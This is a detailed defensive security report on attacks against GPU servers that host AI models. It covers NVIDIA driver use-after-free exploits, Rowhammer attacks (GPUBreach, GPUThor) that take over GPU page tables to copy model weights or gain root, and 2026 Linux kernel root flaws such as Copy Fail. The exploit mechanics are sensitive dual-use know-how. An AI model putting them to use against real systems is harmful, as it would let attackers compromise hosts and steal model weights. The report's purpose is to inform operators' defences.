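In October 2025, Quarkslab published an attack that let an unprivileged process take control of the kernel through NVIDIA's open modules. Its researchers had tested the driver's memory-management commands by hand and found two flaws. One crashes part of the driver, and the other makes that crash exploitable.

The crash comes from CVE-2025-23300. NVIDIA's driver lets a program allocate a type of memory that does not belong to any GPU. If the program then tried to map that memory through the unified-memory module, the driver tried to look up the memory's GPU without checking that there was one, an error called a null-pointer dereference. Linux normally handles such an error in the kernel by killing the process that caused it and keeping the rest of the machine running.

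By itself, this flaw looks minor. A copy of NVIDIA's October bulletin, *Security Bulletin* (2025), has a matching entry that lists denial of service as the only consequence.

CVE-2025-23280 made the consequences much worse. While certain operations run, the driver keeps a record of each one in a tree shared across the whole driver. It stored each record on the requesting process's kernel stack, a small working area that the kernel gives every process, and removed the record when the operation finished. The crash interrupted an operation before the driver could remove its record. The kernel then freed the dead process's stack, but the tree still contained a pointer to it. The driver would follow this dangling pointer the next time any process opened the GPU's device file.

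The attacker's process now had to get its own data into the freed memory. Quarkslab's researchers did this with buffers from the laptop's webcam driver, which a program can write to while the kernel also has them mapped. The GPU driver then treated the attacker's data as part of its own tree. By changing this data, the researchers first learned where certain things were in kernel memory. They then got the driver to write a pointer to a location they had chosen, which gave them control over the kernel's record of an open file. This let them call kernel functions and read and write kernel memory, and they finally gave their process root's credentials. Linux randomises several of the locations the attack depended on, which made the exploit more complicated, but the program could find them as it ran.

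The test machine was a ThinkPad laptop with a small NVIDIA T550 GPU, running Ubuntu 24.04. It used the server edition of Ubuntu's NVIDIA driver package, version 570.86.15, so the vulnerable driver code was not specific to laptops. The exploit as published would still face several obstacles on a server:

- It depends on careful timing and on the layout of kernel memory. Quarkslab expects it to fail most of the time on a machine under constant heavy load, which describes a busy serving node well.
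- Servers rarely have webcams. An attacker would need another way to fill the freed memory, and some systems restrict access to video devices anyway.
- After the crash, most new calls to NVIDIA's driver hang, because the dead process never released its locks. New GPU jobs would fail, and an operator might notice. The researchers think an attacker with kernel access could release the locks, but they did not test this.
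- An operator can set Linux to halt on any kernel error of this kind. On such a machine the attack would end with the initial crash.

The first two are engineering problems that a determined attacker might solve. The hanging driver is a bigger obstacle to copying weights out of GPU memory, because programs normally reach that memory through the driver. It would not protect a copy of the weights in main memory.

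The repair may also be incomplete. NVIDIA fixed the crash by skipping the GPU-specific steps for memory that has no associated GPU. It addressed the dangling pointer by adding a safer way to store the records, but Quarkslab found that the driver seemed to use it only in the function where this crash occurred. Many other operations still put their records on the stack. A crash during one of them might leave the same kind of dangling pointer, though Quarkslab did not test whether these operations are exploitable.

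If so, NVIDIA's ratings of other crashes matter. The copy of the October bulletin lists three null-pointer flaws in the Linux driver, including the one that matches Quarkslab's, and gives denial of service as the only effect of each. That rating is right only if the crashing process leaves nothing dangerous behind. An operator who delayed an update because it fixed only crashes would be relying on that assumption.

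Operators may have little time to install a fix before a working exploit is public. Quarkslab reported the flaws on 18 June 2025. NVIDIA at first could not reproduce them, then planned to release fixes by mid-January 2026 and asked Quarkslab to wait until then. Quarkslab refused but allowed an extra 30 days. NVIDIA released the fixes on 9 October, 113 days after the report, and Quarkslab published its findings with the complete exploit five days later. Installing a driver update on a serving node can interrupt the model. In its advice on the May 2026 flaws, OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, warned that some updates may require restarting GPU jobs or rebooting. It advised administrators to start with GPU machines that several users share or that run outside code.

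### Searching for flaws automatically

Quarkslab's researchers found the flaws by hand, but much of the search for kernel flaws is automated through fuzzing, in which a tool sends a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. GPU drivers are hard to fuzz. Most random data sent to NVIDIA's resource manager will fail its early checks, because a meaningful request has to refer to objects the program has already created and use the parameter format for that class or command. NVIDIA's published header files supply many of the formats a fuzzer needs, and recordings of real programs, like those gVisor's developers made to learn which commands CUDA uses, can supply valid sequences to modify. The tests also generally need a real GPU, which makes it harder to run thousands of them at once.

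In the Quarkslab case, a fuzzer that caused the initial crash would have reported only an ordinary null-pointer error. To find the dangling pointer, it would have had to keep using the driver after the crash, when most calls to it were hanging. Testing tools often restart the machine at that point, which removes the evidence.

Fuzzing is also poorly suited to permission errors such as CVE-2026-24194, because nothing crashes when a driver wrongly grants a request. To detect the error, the fuzzer would need a description of who should be allowed to do what, which someone would have to write for every object and command.

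### Reducing what a process can reach

The simplest measure is to block processes that don't need the GPU from opening its device files. An attacker who controls one of those processes then has to look for flaws elsewhere in Linux. This works for log collectors, web front ends and many other programs on a serving node. It is harder to apply to monitoring agents that report the GPU's temperature or load, since they usually get these figures from the driver.

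Operators can also give each container only the numbered files of the GPUs assigned to it. This helps keep one customer's jobs away from another's GPU, but it hardly reduces the kernel's attack surface, because the numbered files all give access to the same driver code and the container still needs the shared control file and the unified-memory file.

The system-call filter seccomp can allow some ioctls and block others, but it does not examine data that an ioctl passes through memory. gVisor's developers point out that, with NVIDIA's driver, this data includes the class of object a program is creating and the control command it is sending, so seccomp cannot filter on either. CUDA needs the ioctl for control commands, and a filter that permits that ioctl permits every control command. Seccomp also could not have distinguished the GPU-less memory in Quarkslab's attack from other types of memory.

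gVisor's proxy can make these distinctions. A program inside the sandbox sends its ioctl to gVisor, which runs as an ordinary process outside the kernel. gVisor copies the parameters into its own memory, checks that it knows the command, and only then sends its own request to the real driver. It refuses commands that its developers have not added. A proxy of this kind could block a rare type of memory while allowing the common ones, provided that normal programs can do without it. According to gVisor's *package nvproxy*, the system-call filters on gVisor itself also depend on which driver capabilities the operator has enabled.

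The proxy has still had gaps. In April 2026, ibondarenko1 pointed out that two groups of control commands, one of them older commands for the GSP, skipped these checks, so gVisor forwarded up to 1 MB of data from the sandboxed program to NVIDIA's driver without examining it. The contributor proposed that gVisor reject both groups. A gVisor maintainer agreed with the aim but was not sure that rejecting them was safe, because NVIDIA's libraries had still used commands from one of the groups with version 525 of the driver, though most users of Google's container service had since moved to version 580 or later. The maintainer added that the commands could not be checked individually because they are undocumented. NVIDIA's closed code therefore weakened the filter, even though its kernel modules are open.

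The proxy also cannot make an allowed command safe. If the flaw is in a command that every CUDA program needs, gVisor will pass the attacker's request along. gVisor's developers wrote in 2023 that they could not estimate how many of NVIDIA's past flaws their filtering would have stopped, because the bulletins contained too little information. The bulletins are still not much more specific. For example, the entry for CVE-2026-24194 places the flaw in "a kernel mode layer handler" without identifying the handler. Filtering commands from programs also does not restrict what the driver accepts from the GPU itself, which was the route that Lin and colleagues used in GPUBreach.

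gVisor is more useful against flaws in the rest of Linux, because it handles most other system calls itself instead of passing them to the host. For the GPU, the design document explicitly excludes providing more isolation between jobs than the driver and hardware already offer. One of its developers, Liu (2023), gave the same answer to a user who asked whether gVisor restricts the GPU's direct access to main memory. It adds no hardware-level isolation to what NVIDIA's driver sets up.

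All these measures leave the driver in the kernel. An operator can instead run it in a virtual machine with the job that uses it, or the driver's developers can move most of it into an ordinary process, so that taking over the driver no longer means taking over the kernel. Metzger and colleagues built a version of the second design. A user-mode driver would still be dangerous if it controlled the GPU's page tables, so they moved that control into a small, separate kernel component, which the operating system's developers would check.

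In Metzger and colleagues' tests, general computing jobs took 7.9% longer on average when the GPU driver ran outside the kernel, an arrangement people have long assumed would be too slow. The slowdown ranged from almost nothing to 48.2%, depending partly on how often a program submitted work to the GPU. Large AI models often submit work in big batches, which would reduce the slowdown, but the researchers did not test an AI server. They used a driver for Arm's Mali GPUs on an experimental Arm processor, running an operating system related to FreeBSD instead of Linux. Moving NVIDIA's driver out of the kernel would require changes to both the driver and the kernel, which an operator could hardly make alone.

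## What the driver accepts from the GPU without checking

An attacker's data can enter NVIDIA's driver through an ioctl, but also through messages that the GPU writes into host memory for the driver to read. A program with enough control over the GPU can forge those messages. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto did this to get a root shell on a machine with its IOMMU switched on.

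### Messages from the GPU

The driver sets aside buffers in host memory where the GPU can report events, such as failed memory accesses, by DMA. The GSP puts its notifications in a message queue. The GPU's memory management unit records each failed access in a fault buffer, with the address and the part of the GPU responsible.

Many of these records contain numbers that the driver acts on. For example, a long message from the GSP takes up several places in the queue, and the driver uses the number of places to decide how much to copy. It uses other values as loop limits or array positions. If any of these values is too large, the driver reads or writes past the end of the memory it should be using, an error called an out-of-bounds access.

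Kernel programmers know to check numbers like these when they come from a user's program. Lin and colleagues inspected NVIDIA's source code by hand and found dozens of places where the driver accepts them from the GPU without checking them. The driver reads more than a dozen fields from the fault buffer without checking them. The source code includes debugging checks for some of those fields, but NVIDIA's release builds leave them out.

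The driver's trust in the buffers would be reasonable if only the GSP and the memory management unit could write to them. The message queue has a checksum and a sequence number, but these only detect accidental corruption and do not prove who wrote a message. A GPU program can also write to any host memory that its page tables map. The driver can therefore trust the buffers only while attackers cannot control the GPU's page tables.

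### Taking over the GPU's page tables

GPUBreach gets that control through Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge. Rapid accesses to one row make charge leak from the rows beside it, so a bit there may flip before the chip next refreshes it. Modern chips try to detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but attackers get around this by mixing in accesses to decoy rows.

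Researchers have known about Rowhammer in CPU memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a separate graphics card, with up to eight bit flips across four banks (sections of a memory chip) on an NVIDIA RTX A6000. The flips were enough to ruin a machine-learning model's accuracy, but they landed in the model's data and gave the attacker no new access.

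GPUBreach targets the attacker's own GPU page tables with bit flips, because one flipped bit can redirect an entry to a different page. If that page holds more of the attacker's page tables, the attacker's GPU program can edit them like ordinary data and give itself access to any GPU memory.

Hammering six memory banks produced 34 bit flips, nine of them in a useful position. Finding each useful flip took about three hours on average. After this search, taking control of the page tables took less than 20 seconds.

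This stage may be enough for an attacker who wants a model's weights. Copying a complete model with around seven billion parameters took about a minute and a half, much longer than the researchers' short reads of 2 MB would suggest. At that pace, copying a 125 GB share of a large model would take roughly 4 to 12 minutes, depending on whether the copy covered the whole card or only the model. The researchers tested models from four families and used the copied data to identify each one's family, but they did not rebuild a working model from it.

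Weights are also an easy target because they stay in place. When the researchers tried to recover a cryptographic key that was in GPU memory for less than a millisecond, they succeeded in only 44 of 1,000 attempts.

The attacker can change GPU memory as well as read it. The researchers altered one instruction in NVIDIA's cuBLAS mathematics library while it was in GPU memory, which cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%. The weights were unchanged, so checking them would not have revealed the attack.

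### Why the IOMMU did not stop the attack

An attacker who controls one GPU can reach only the part of a large model stored on that card. With root on the host, the attacker can also reach the other GPUs and any copy of the weights in main memory.

When enabled, the IOMMU limits the GPU to the host memory that the driver has opened to it. Without it, a GPU program that controls its page tables can write anywhere in main memory, including the kernel's credential records. In GPUBreach, the IOMMU left the attacker with access to little more than the driver's own buffers.

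The attacker's GPU program replaced a message in the GSP's queue with one whose stated length was too large for the driver to handle. The driver copied the message into a kernel buffer without checking that it would fit. The copy ran past the end of the buffer and overwrote a neighbouring record containing an address the driver would later write to. This gave the attacker the four-byte kernel write that they used to give their process root privileges.

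The IOMMU let the forged message through because the GPU had permission to write to the message queue, and the GSP could not work without that permission. The IOMMU does not distinguish between the GSP and a GPU program on the same card, or examine the values they write. The damaging write itself came from the CPU, running the driver's code in kernel mode, and the IOMMU does not check the CPU's memory accesses.

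The attack corrupted the queue, and the GPU needed a reset before anyone could use it again. The rest of the machine kept running. On a serving node, the operator would probably notice that the model had stopped, but might think it was an ordinary GPU fault.

Security researchers had already warned that an IOMMU does not make a malicious device safe. Thunderclap took over computers with the IOMMU on in 2019, but the attacker had to plug in custom hardware. GPUBreach uses the server's own GPU as the malicious device, so the attacker only needs to be able to run programs on it.

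### Which machines are at risk

Lin and colleagues demonstrated the whole attack, from real bit flips to root access, only on the A6000, which has GDDR6 memory, and only with error correction off. The security conference's reviewers accepted the paper but listed the use of a single GPU as a concern. The setup was still realistic, since the researchers found two cloud providers renting out such cards with error correction off by default.

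The attack had other requirements:

- It needed unified memory, which GPU containers generally have, to steer the placement of page tables.
- One stage of the preparation used 16 GB of GPU memory. A card that is almost full of weights and working data might not have that much free.
- The researchers assumed that the attacker could already find the kernel's data despite address randomisation, and cited other work on how to do so.

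The driver flaws are much more widespread than the bit flips. The host stage worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05 and does not depend on the GPU model. The researchers repeated it on a laptop RTX 3080 and a data-centre L4. They saw no bit flips on either, so they simulated them.

Most GPUs that run the largest models use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips beside the processor. GPUBreach did not produce real bit flips in HBM. Lin and colleagues also list the result as unknown when NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode or Multi-Instance GPU, which divides one card into partitions, is on. But Rowhammer is only one possible way to control a GPU's page tables. A flaw in the GPU's firmware might be another, and the driver on a server with HBM would then read the forged messages in the same way.

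### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Two other teams published similar attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, in 2026. Both corrupt GPU page tables and then take over the host, but they need the IOMMU to be off because they write to the kernel's memory directly instead of exploiting a flaw in the driver. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), GDDRHammer attacks the last-level page table, while GeForge attacks the page directory above it, which records where the page tables are. Wan explains in *GeForge* that a single bit flip is enough to point the GPU to a fake page table. GeForge also worked on a consumer card, the RTX 3060, where it caused 1,171 flips.

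### Error correction and GPUThor

Turning on error correction stopped all of these attacks, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA recommended it after GPUHammer. But a year later, in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got root on an A6000 with both error correction and the IOMMU on.

Earlier GPU attacks accessed the decoy rows about as often as the rows that caused bit flips. GPUThor concentrates on the rows that cause flips, accessing them 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did. The table compares the five attacks, with flips counted while error correction was off.

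| Attack | Flips per GB on an RTX A6000 | Most serious result | IOMMU | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged a model's accuracy | Not relevant | Off |
| GeForge | 18 | Root on the host | Off | Off |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Root on the host | On | Off |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Root on the host | Off | Off |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Root on the host | On | On |

The A6000's error correction can repair one wrong bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like a single error, so the hardware "repairs" a bit that was correct and continues. With error correction on, GPUThor caused one such triple error in four banks of memory, in a position the attacker could use. The researchers then used the driver flaw from GPUBreach to become root.

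They also caused 94 double errors, 26 of them in useful positions. The GPU detects a double error and shuts down every program running on it, but this takes about 10 milliseconds, and the corrupted page table works until then. GPUBreach's method of getting past the IOMMU needs more time than that, so the double errors led to root only with the IOMMU off. In this sample, switching on the IOMMU cut the number of usable errors from 27 to one, which made the attack much harder but still possible.

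Error correction also slows the attacker. Finding usable errors without crashing the GPU took about four days, compared with under a minute when error correction was off. The final stage still took less than two minutes. Four days of hammering produces many corrected errors, which an operator can watch for. However, the GPU's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reported that the attack gave root on four workstation cards with error correction on. The researchers showed this only on the A6000, because they rented the other three from a cloud provider that did not let them turn error correction on.

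GPUThor caused no bit flips on several newer or data-centre cards, including the A10, L4 and L40, or on the A30, the only card tested that uses HBM. This is encouraging for operators of large models, but the researchers note that bits on those cards may flip under a different access pattern. In 2025, the A6000 looked only slightly vulnerable.

### Checking the GPU's data

Lin and colleagues propose that the driver treat everything it reads from the GPU as untrusted. The driver would copy the data to memory that the GPU cannot write, then check each value there before using it. The copy has to come first because otherwise an attacker's GPU program could change a value after the driver checked it.

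The researchers did not build this or measure its overhead. For a model that fits in GPU memory, the slowdown would probably be small, because the driver does little once the model is running. Programs that rely heavily on unified memory cause more faults and would slow down more. The larger burden is likely to fall on programmers, who would have to decide which values are valid for every field, both at the dozens of known sites and at any that the manual search missed.

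These checks would stop the GPU from taking over the kernel, but not from reading another process's weights in GPU memory. Preventing that requires protecting the GPU's page tables. The driver could keep them well away from ordinary data, so that no program controls a neighbouring row. It could also stop using small memory pages. The attack would then need more memory than most GPUs have, but some unified-memory accesses could become up to 256 times slower. Error correction uses 6.25% of the memory on GDDR cards and slows them by up to 10%.

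### NVIDIA's response

Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025. NVIDIA replied that it might update its security notice about Rowhammer, which would not address the flaws in its driver. Gururaj Saileshwar, one of the researchers, attributed the takeover of the host to "memory-safety bugs in the NVIDIA driver" in a post quoted by The Hacker News (2026). NVIDIA can fix those bugs in software even if the memory chips remain vulnerable to Rowhammer.

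NVIDIA issued new advice on 21 August 2026 in response to GPUThor. According to OSG (2026), NVIDIA recommends using error correction and the IOMMU together, monitoring memory errors and unexpected GPU resets, and reviewing who shares each GPU. NVIDIA also states that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the attack on the host. GPUThor's results fit "substantially limit" but not "block", because of the triple error. NVIDIA has not assigned a CVE to GPUThor, so an operator who tracks only CVEs could miss it.

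It is unclear whether NVIDIA has added the missing checks to its driver. OSG's summary of the August advice mentions none, and warns that a driver update alone does not fully solve the hardware problem. GPUThor shows that the driver flaw could still be exploited on the researchers' machine, but does not give the driver version. Some of the 98 flaws in NVIDIA's September 2026 bulletin could be among the sites that Lin and colleagues found, but NVIDIA's entries are usually too vague to tell. The GPUBreach code is public, so NVIDIA's customers could test a current driver with simulated bit flips, as the researchers did on the L4.

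## How often Linux kernel flaws give an attacker root

An attacker on a GPU node can get root through a flaw outside NVIDIA's driver, because any process can also make system calls to the rest of the Linux kernel. News reports often confuse three numbers: the thousands of CVEs the kernel project publishes each year, the small share describing flaws that could give an ordinary process root, and the even smaller share with a working exploit that an attacker can download. In 2026, researchers published such exploits for at least eleven kernel flaws, ten of which became public between late April and early July.

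### What the CVE count measures

The kernel's developers assign CVEs for their own code, and nearly every fix gets one. According to the security analyst Will Dormann, they reason that an attacker might be able to turn almost any kernel bug into a vulnerability, so sorting the dangerous bugs from the rest isn't worth their time. The kernel ranks second in the number of CVEs created, according to the notes to an OpenSSF podcast with Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux. That number doesn't include flaws in NVIDIA's driver, because its modules are outside the official kernel source.

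The publication dates of kernel CVEs can also be misleading. More than 400 were published on one Sunday in July 2026. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026) explained in the mailing-list thread *432 Linux kernel CVEs* that the review queue had built up over six straight weeks of conferences and holidays.

The number of CVEs fixed in each Linux release has still risen over the long term. According to TechSpot (2026), it averaged about 500 for releases 6.9 to 6.19, then rose to about 1,000 with Linux 7.0 and passed 1,500 with 7.2. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives higher figures from the same Kroah-Hartman chart, about 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2. According to a report quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026), Linux 7.3 might pass 2,000. A new release comes out every nine or ten weeks, so the yearly total has gone from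 a little under 3,000 to roughly 10,000.

Linux Magazine points out that people finding more flaws does not mean the kernel contains more. AI tools found most of the recent ones, many in drivers for hardware that hardly anyone still owns. In 2026 the maintainers deleted a batch of old drivers and the whole subsystem for ISDN telephone lines, partly to stop getting such reports.

Kroah-Hartman suggests that operators shorten the list by ignoring fixes that change none of the files used to build their own kernel. On a normal system, this leaves about 10% of the total. With 2,000 CVEs per release, that is still around three a day.

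The 10% figure counts flaws in code that a machine uses, whether or not an attacker could exploit them. It also depends on whether "uses" includes modules that the kernel loads only when a program needs them. Distributions ship many of these modules with their kernels, and Copy Fail, the best-known kernel flaw of 2026, was in one. An operator who checked only the modules already loaded on a GPU server might well have concluded that Copy Fail didn't affect the server.

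### A triage of 481 CVEs

Sultan Alsawaf (2026), a kernel developer at the Linux vendor CIQ, replied in the same thread with an attempt to find the flaws that matter. Alsawaf had a set of Anthropic's language models examine all 481 kernel CVEs published between 1 and 23 July 2026. The models worked in stages, ordered from the cheapest per flaw to the most expensive.

| What the models did | CVEs left |
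|---|---|
| Started with every CVE in the batch | 481 |
| Screened each one by its description and other metadata | 267 |
| Read the code change that fixed the flaw and rated the impact | 63 |
| Studied the kernel source to see whether an attacker could exploit it | 27 |
| Tried to refute each remaining finding, then ranked the results | 9 |

The discarded CVEs show what kinds of bugs the total includes. One describes a false warning, another a boot crash that requires an unusual build option, and a third missing entries in an audit log.

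Alsawaf concluded that none of the 481 flaws called for an emergency update on ordinary machines. The nine singled out in the report matter only in particular setups. One affects only machines with an Intel network controller from about 2009 running in a mode few people choose. Two are in the code that supports AMD's encrypted virtual machines, and one of those lets a guest take over its host. Others affect only machines acting as a certain type of storage server.

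A GPU node is more likely to be exposed to the two flaws in network file systems. In one, a malicious file server could run code in the kernel of a machine that reads from it. Any local process can reach the other flaw on a machine that mounts a 9p share, a type of shared folder common in virtual machines and some container setups. A node that loads weights over a network may well use a network file system, although the operator usually controls the server.

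The models also checked whether an attacker could combine several weaker flaws to get root. They found one plausible pair, a memory leak and a use-after-free, but the attack would need several steps that nobody has shown to work.

The triage cost about $192, or 40 cents per CVE, not counting the later write-up and some further checks. Any operator of a large GPU cluster could afford to repeat it for every release. Alsawaf warns that a single pass by a model is unreliable. Later passes showed that two supposed routes to root did not work, and corrected the reasoning about a third flaw. But only the 27 finalists went through the attempt at refutation. The models had set aside 214 CVEs based on metadata alone, with some cheap double-checking, and a mistake there would be much harder to notice.

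At least one of the reasons for dismissing flaws is a poor guide for operators. The models discarded CVE-2026-53359, a use-after-free in Linux's virtual machine support, because the kernel project had already fixed it, but a fix in the official source protects only the machines that have installed it. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* lists the same flaw under the name Januscape, dates it to 7 July and records a public exploit.

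Alsawaf turned to language models because the usual severity scores were so little help, and gave the example of Copy Fail, which scored 7.8 out of 10. The scoring formula gives the same score to most flaws that let an ordinary local account take full control of a machine without much difficulty. Two of the NVIDIA permission errors from May 2026 also scored 7.8. The score doesn't reflect whether an exploit works on nearly every Linux server or only on a rare configuration.

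### Copy Fail

Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) let any local process change files it was only allowed to read. *Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), an account by the researchers who found the flaw, traces it to changes that different developers made over six years.

Linux lets ordinary programs ask the kernel to encrypt or decrypt data. In 2011 developers added an encryption routine for secure network connections. It used its caller's output memory as scratch space, which did no harm because only other kernel code could call it. In 2015 a rewrite made the routine write four bytes past the end of its output. The same year, another change let ordinary programs use this type of encryption and pass in data straight from the page cache, the kernel's in-memory copies of files. Input and output were still in separate memory, so the stray four bytes landed in the program's own buffer.

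In 2017 a developer tried to make the interface faster by using the same memory for input and output. The output area now included pages from the page cache, so the four bytes could end up in the kernel's copy of a file. An attacker could choose the file, the position and the four bytes.

By repeating the write, an attacker could alter the cached copy of a program that always runs as root, and then run that program. The researchers' exploit, a 732-byte Python script, gave them root on Ubuntu, Amazon Linux, Red Hat Enterprise Linux and SUSE unchanged. Unlike Quarkslab's attack on the NVIDIA driver, Copy Fail did not depend on timing or the layout of kernel memory.

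The attack was also hard to detect afterwards, because the kernel did not mark the page as changed and so never wrote the change to disk. A tool that compared the files on disk with known good copies would find nothing wrong. Containers on a machine share one page cache, so a process in one container could alter files that the host or another container was using.

Nobody reported the flaw for almost nine years. One likely reason is that it is a logic error. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. With Copy Fail, the encryption request returned an ordinary error message and the machine kept running. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, suspected that passing cached file pages to the encryption code might be dangerous. Lee's team gave that hint to an AI scanning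 tool, and about an hour later it ranked Copy Fail first in its results.

Theori reported the flaw on 23 March 2026, and the developers committed the fix to the main kernel source on 1 April. The flaw got its CVE on 22 April, and the researchers published their account and exploit on 29 April. In the four weeks between the fix and the publication, anyone who read the fix in the kernel's public changes and understood it could have written an exploit.

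Many distributions were not ready on 29 April. The announcement archived by Openwall (2026) listed fixes only in kernel versions 6.18.22, 6.19.12 and 7.0. It listed none for 6.12, which the researchers' Red Hat and SUSE test systems ran, or for 6.17, which their Ubuntu system ran. Dormann blames the way Theori reported the flaw. The researchers appear to have told only the kernel developers, when the usual practice is to warn the major distributions as well. The distributions' only notice was therefore one CVE among hundreds of others.

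UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026), a warning to the university's administrators, mentioned reports of real attacks on 30 April, just one day after the flaw was published. Operators without a fixed kernel could protect themselves by blocking the affected module from loading.

### The other root flaws of 2026

The table lists kernel flaws that became public after Copy Fail and can give an attacker root. Most entries for May to July follow the Wisconsin tracker. The tracker's dates can be late (it lists Copy Fail under 18 May), so the table puts "by" before any date that comes only from the tracker.

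| Flaw | Public in 2026 | In Linux since, where known | What the attacker needs | Public exploit | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty Frag | 7 May | – | A local process and certain networking modules | Yes | Sources disagree |
| Fragnesia | 13 May | – | Much the same as Dirty Frag | Yes | None |
| Dirty Decrypt | By 19 May | – | A local process and the rxrpc networking module | Yes | None |
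| PinTheft | By 20 May | – | A local process and the RDS networking modules | Yes | None |
| DirtyClone | By 24 May | – | A local process; the flaw is in network packet handling | Yes | None |
| CIFSwitch | By 28 May | – | A local process and the tools for Windows file shares | Yes | None |
| pedit COW | By 30 June | – | A local process and a module that edits network packets | Yes | None |
| Bad Epoll | By 3 July | 2023 | A local process | Yes | Yes |
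| Januscape | By 7 July | – | Control of a virtual machine on the host | Yes | None |
| GhostLock | During 2026 | 2011 | A local process | Demonstrated by its finders | None reported |
| CVE-2026-98432 | 15 October | 2016 | A network connection to certain servers, with no local process | Demonstrated by Anthropic | None reported |
| ZDI-CAN-33367 | 20 October | – | A local process and, for the public exploit, user namespaces | Yes | None by 24 October |
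| NFS2ROOT | November | About 2014 | Probably NFS, a network file system | Unclear | Unclear |

Dirty Frag became public before anyone could install a fix. According to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Copy.Fail Linux Vulnerability* (2026), someone broke the agreement to keep it secret, and its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, then published everything. The flaw had no CVE at first, so, as the SANS Internet Storm Center pointed out, an operator who relied on automatic CVE alerts would not have heard of it. Techzine's *It's raining Linux vulnerabilities* reports that attackers have used Dirty Frag, but the Wisconsin tracker reports that they have not.

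FOSS Force (2026) counted Fragnesia as the third such flaw in two weeks. It is a separate error in a similar part of the networking code. According to the University of Michigan's notice *Linux Kernel Vulnerability "Dirty Frag" and Variants* (2026), machines that already had the temporary protections against Dirty Frag were safe from Fragnesia too. Those protections turn off kernel features that VPNs need.

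The fix for Dirty Frag also missed a related path. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys and reports flaws, sent six reports to public mailing lists in October. One, ZDI-CAN-33367, included a working exploit, and at the time the kernel project had neither merged a fix nor assigned a CVE. A Linux support company used the exploit to get root on current versions of Ubuntu, Debian and AlmaLinux.

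Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* describes GhostLock, a use-after-free in futexes, which programs use to coordinate their threads. The exploit takes about five seconds, works 97% of the time and can break out of a container. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Linux users beware*, reported on 27 November that NFS2ROOT was a 12-year-old heap overflow, in which the kernel writes past the end of an allocated block of memory.

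### Which of these flaws affect a GPU server

None of the exploits requires a person at a keyboard. Most require only an ordinary process, which the attacker is assumed to have already.

GhostLock and Bad Epoll are the hardest to avoid. Almost every substantial program on a server uses futexes, and network programs usually use epoll to wait for input. Operators can't switch off either feature, so the only real remedy is a patched kernel. A GPU server can often do without the modules behind Copy Fail, Dirty Frag, PinTheft and Dirty Decrypt, unless it depends on a VPN that needs them. It is unlikely to need tools for Windows file shares. Januscape matters only to operators who run virtual machines, and NFS2ROOT probably only to those who use NFS, which is common on computing clusters.

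CVE-2026-98432 is different because the attacker doesn't have to be on the machine. It is a use-after-free in the code that sets up network connections, and according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-98432* (2026) it affects kernels back to version 4.4. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes how an internal model turned the flaw into a remote takeover that required no user action.

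The exploit works on servers that accept multipath TCP, which lets one connection use several network routes. The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports that programs written in Go have accepted multipath TCP by default since Go 1.24. Kubernetes, which manages containers on many GPU clusters, is written in Go, as are many monitoring tools. An attacker who can reach such a program over the network might get root on a GPU node without first compromising anything on it.

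The kernel's CVE team rated the severity of this flaw 9.8 out of 10, while Linux vendors' scores ranged from 5.9 to 8.1. Red Hat published both the 5.9 and the 8.1, one on its website and the other in an advisory file.

### Are these flaws "very minor"?

Kroah-Hartman thought the excitement in May was overdone. *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), an article for The Register, quotes him as calling the recent flaws "very minor" because few systems still have "untrusted users". He added that kernel developers fix bugs like these every day, but people now name them and publish exploits.

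Forty years ago a typical Unix machine had dozens of people logged in, and any of them might try to become root. A modern server usually runs one organisation's software, and only its administrators log in. An outsider must find another way to run code on it before trying to become root.

But the assumed attacker has already done that, perhaps by taking over a monitoring agent or a log collector. The kernel has no way to tell whether the person behind a process is trustworthy. A compromised log collector runs as an ordinary account and can make the same system calls as a hostile student on a university machine. An attacker may need even less access to start with. *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges* (gHale, 2026) reports that Bad Epoll can be triggered by code inside the Chrome browser's sandbox for web pages, which allows very few system calls.

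Many GPU clusters also run code that their operators did not write. UCLA warned that container clusters, shared notebooks and systems that automatically test new code are especially exposed to Copy Fail. An operator who lets AI agents run programs on a GPU node has chosen to admit untrusted users. Kroah-Hartman's judgement may be right for most Linux machines, but not for GPU clusters that run untrusted code.

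By July, Kroah-Hartman was urging everyone to keep their systems updated while the kernel project worked through the flaws that language models were finding. He said this would take "a very long 18 months at the least".

### How many flaws people have exploited

Public exploits are only some of those that exist. Google's kernelCTF programme pays researchers for working exploits that get root on a Linux server Google has set up. A report of a suspicious crash is not enough. gHale puts the number of flaws exploited this way at about 130, or roughly 40 a year since the programme started in 2023.

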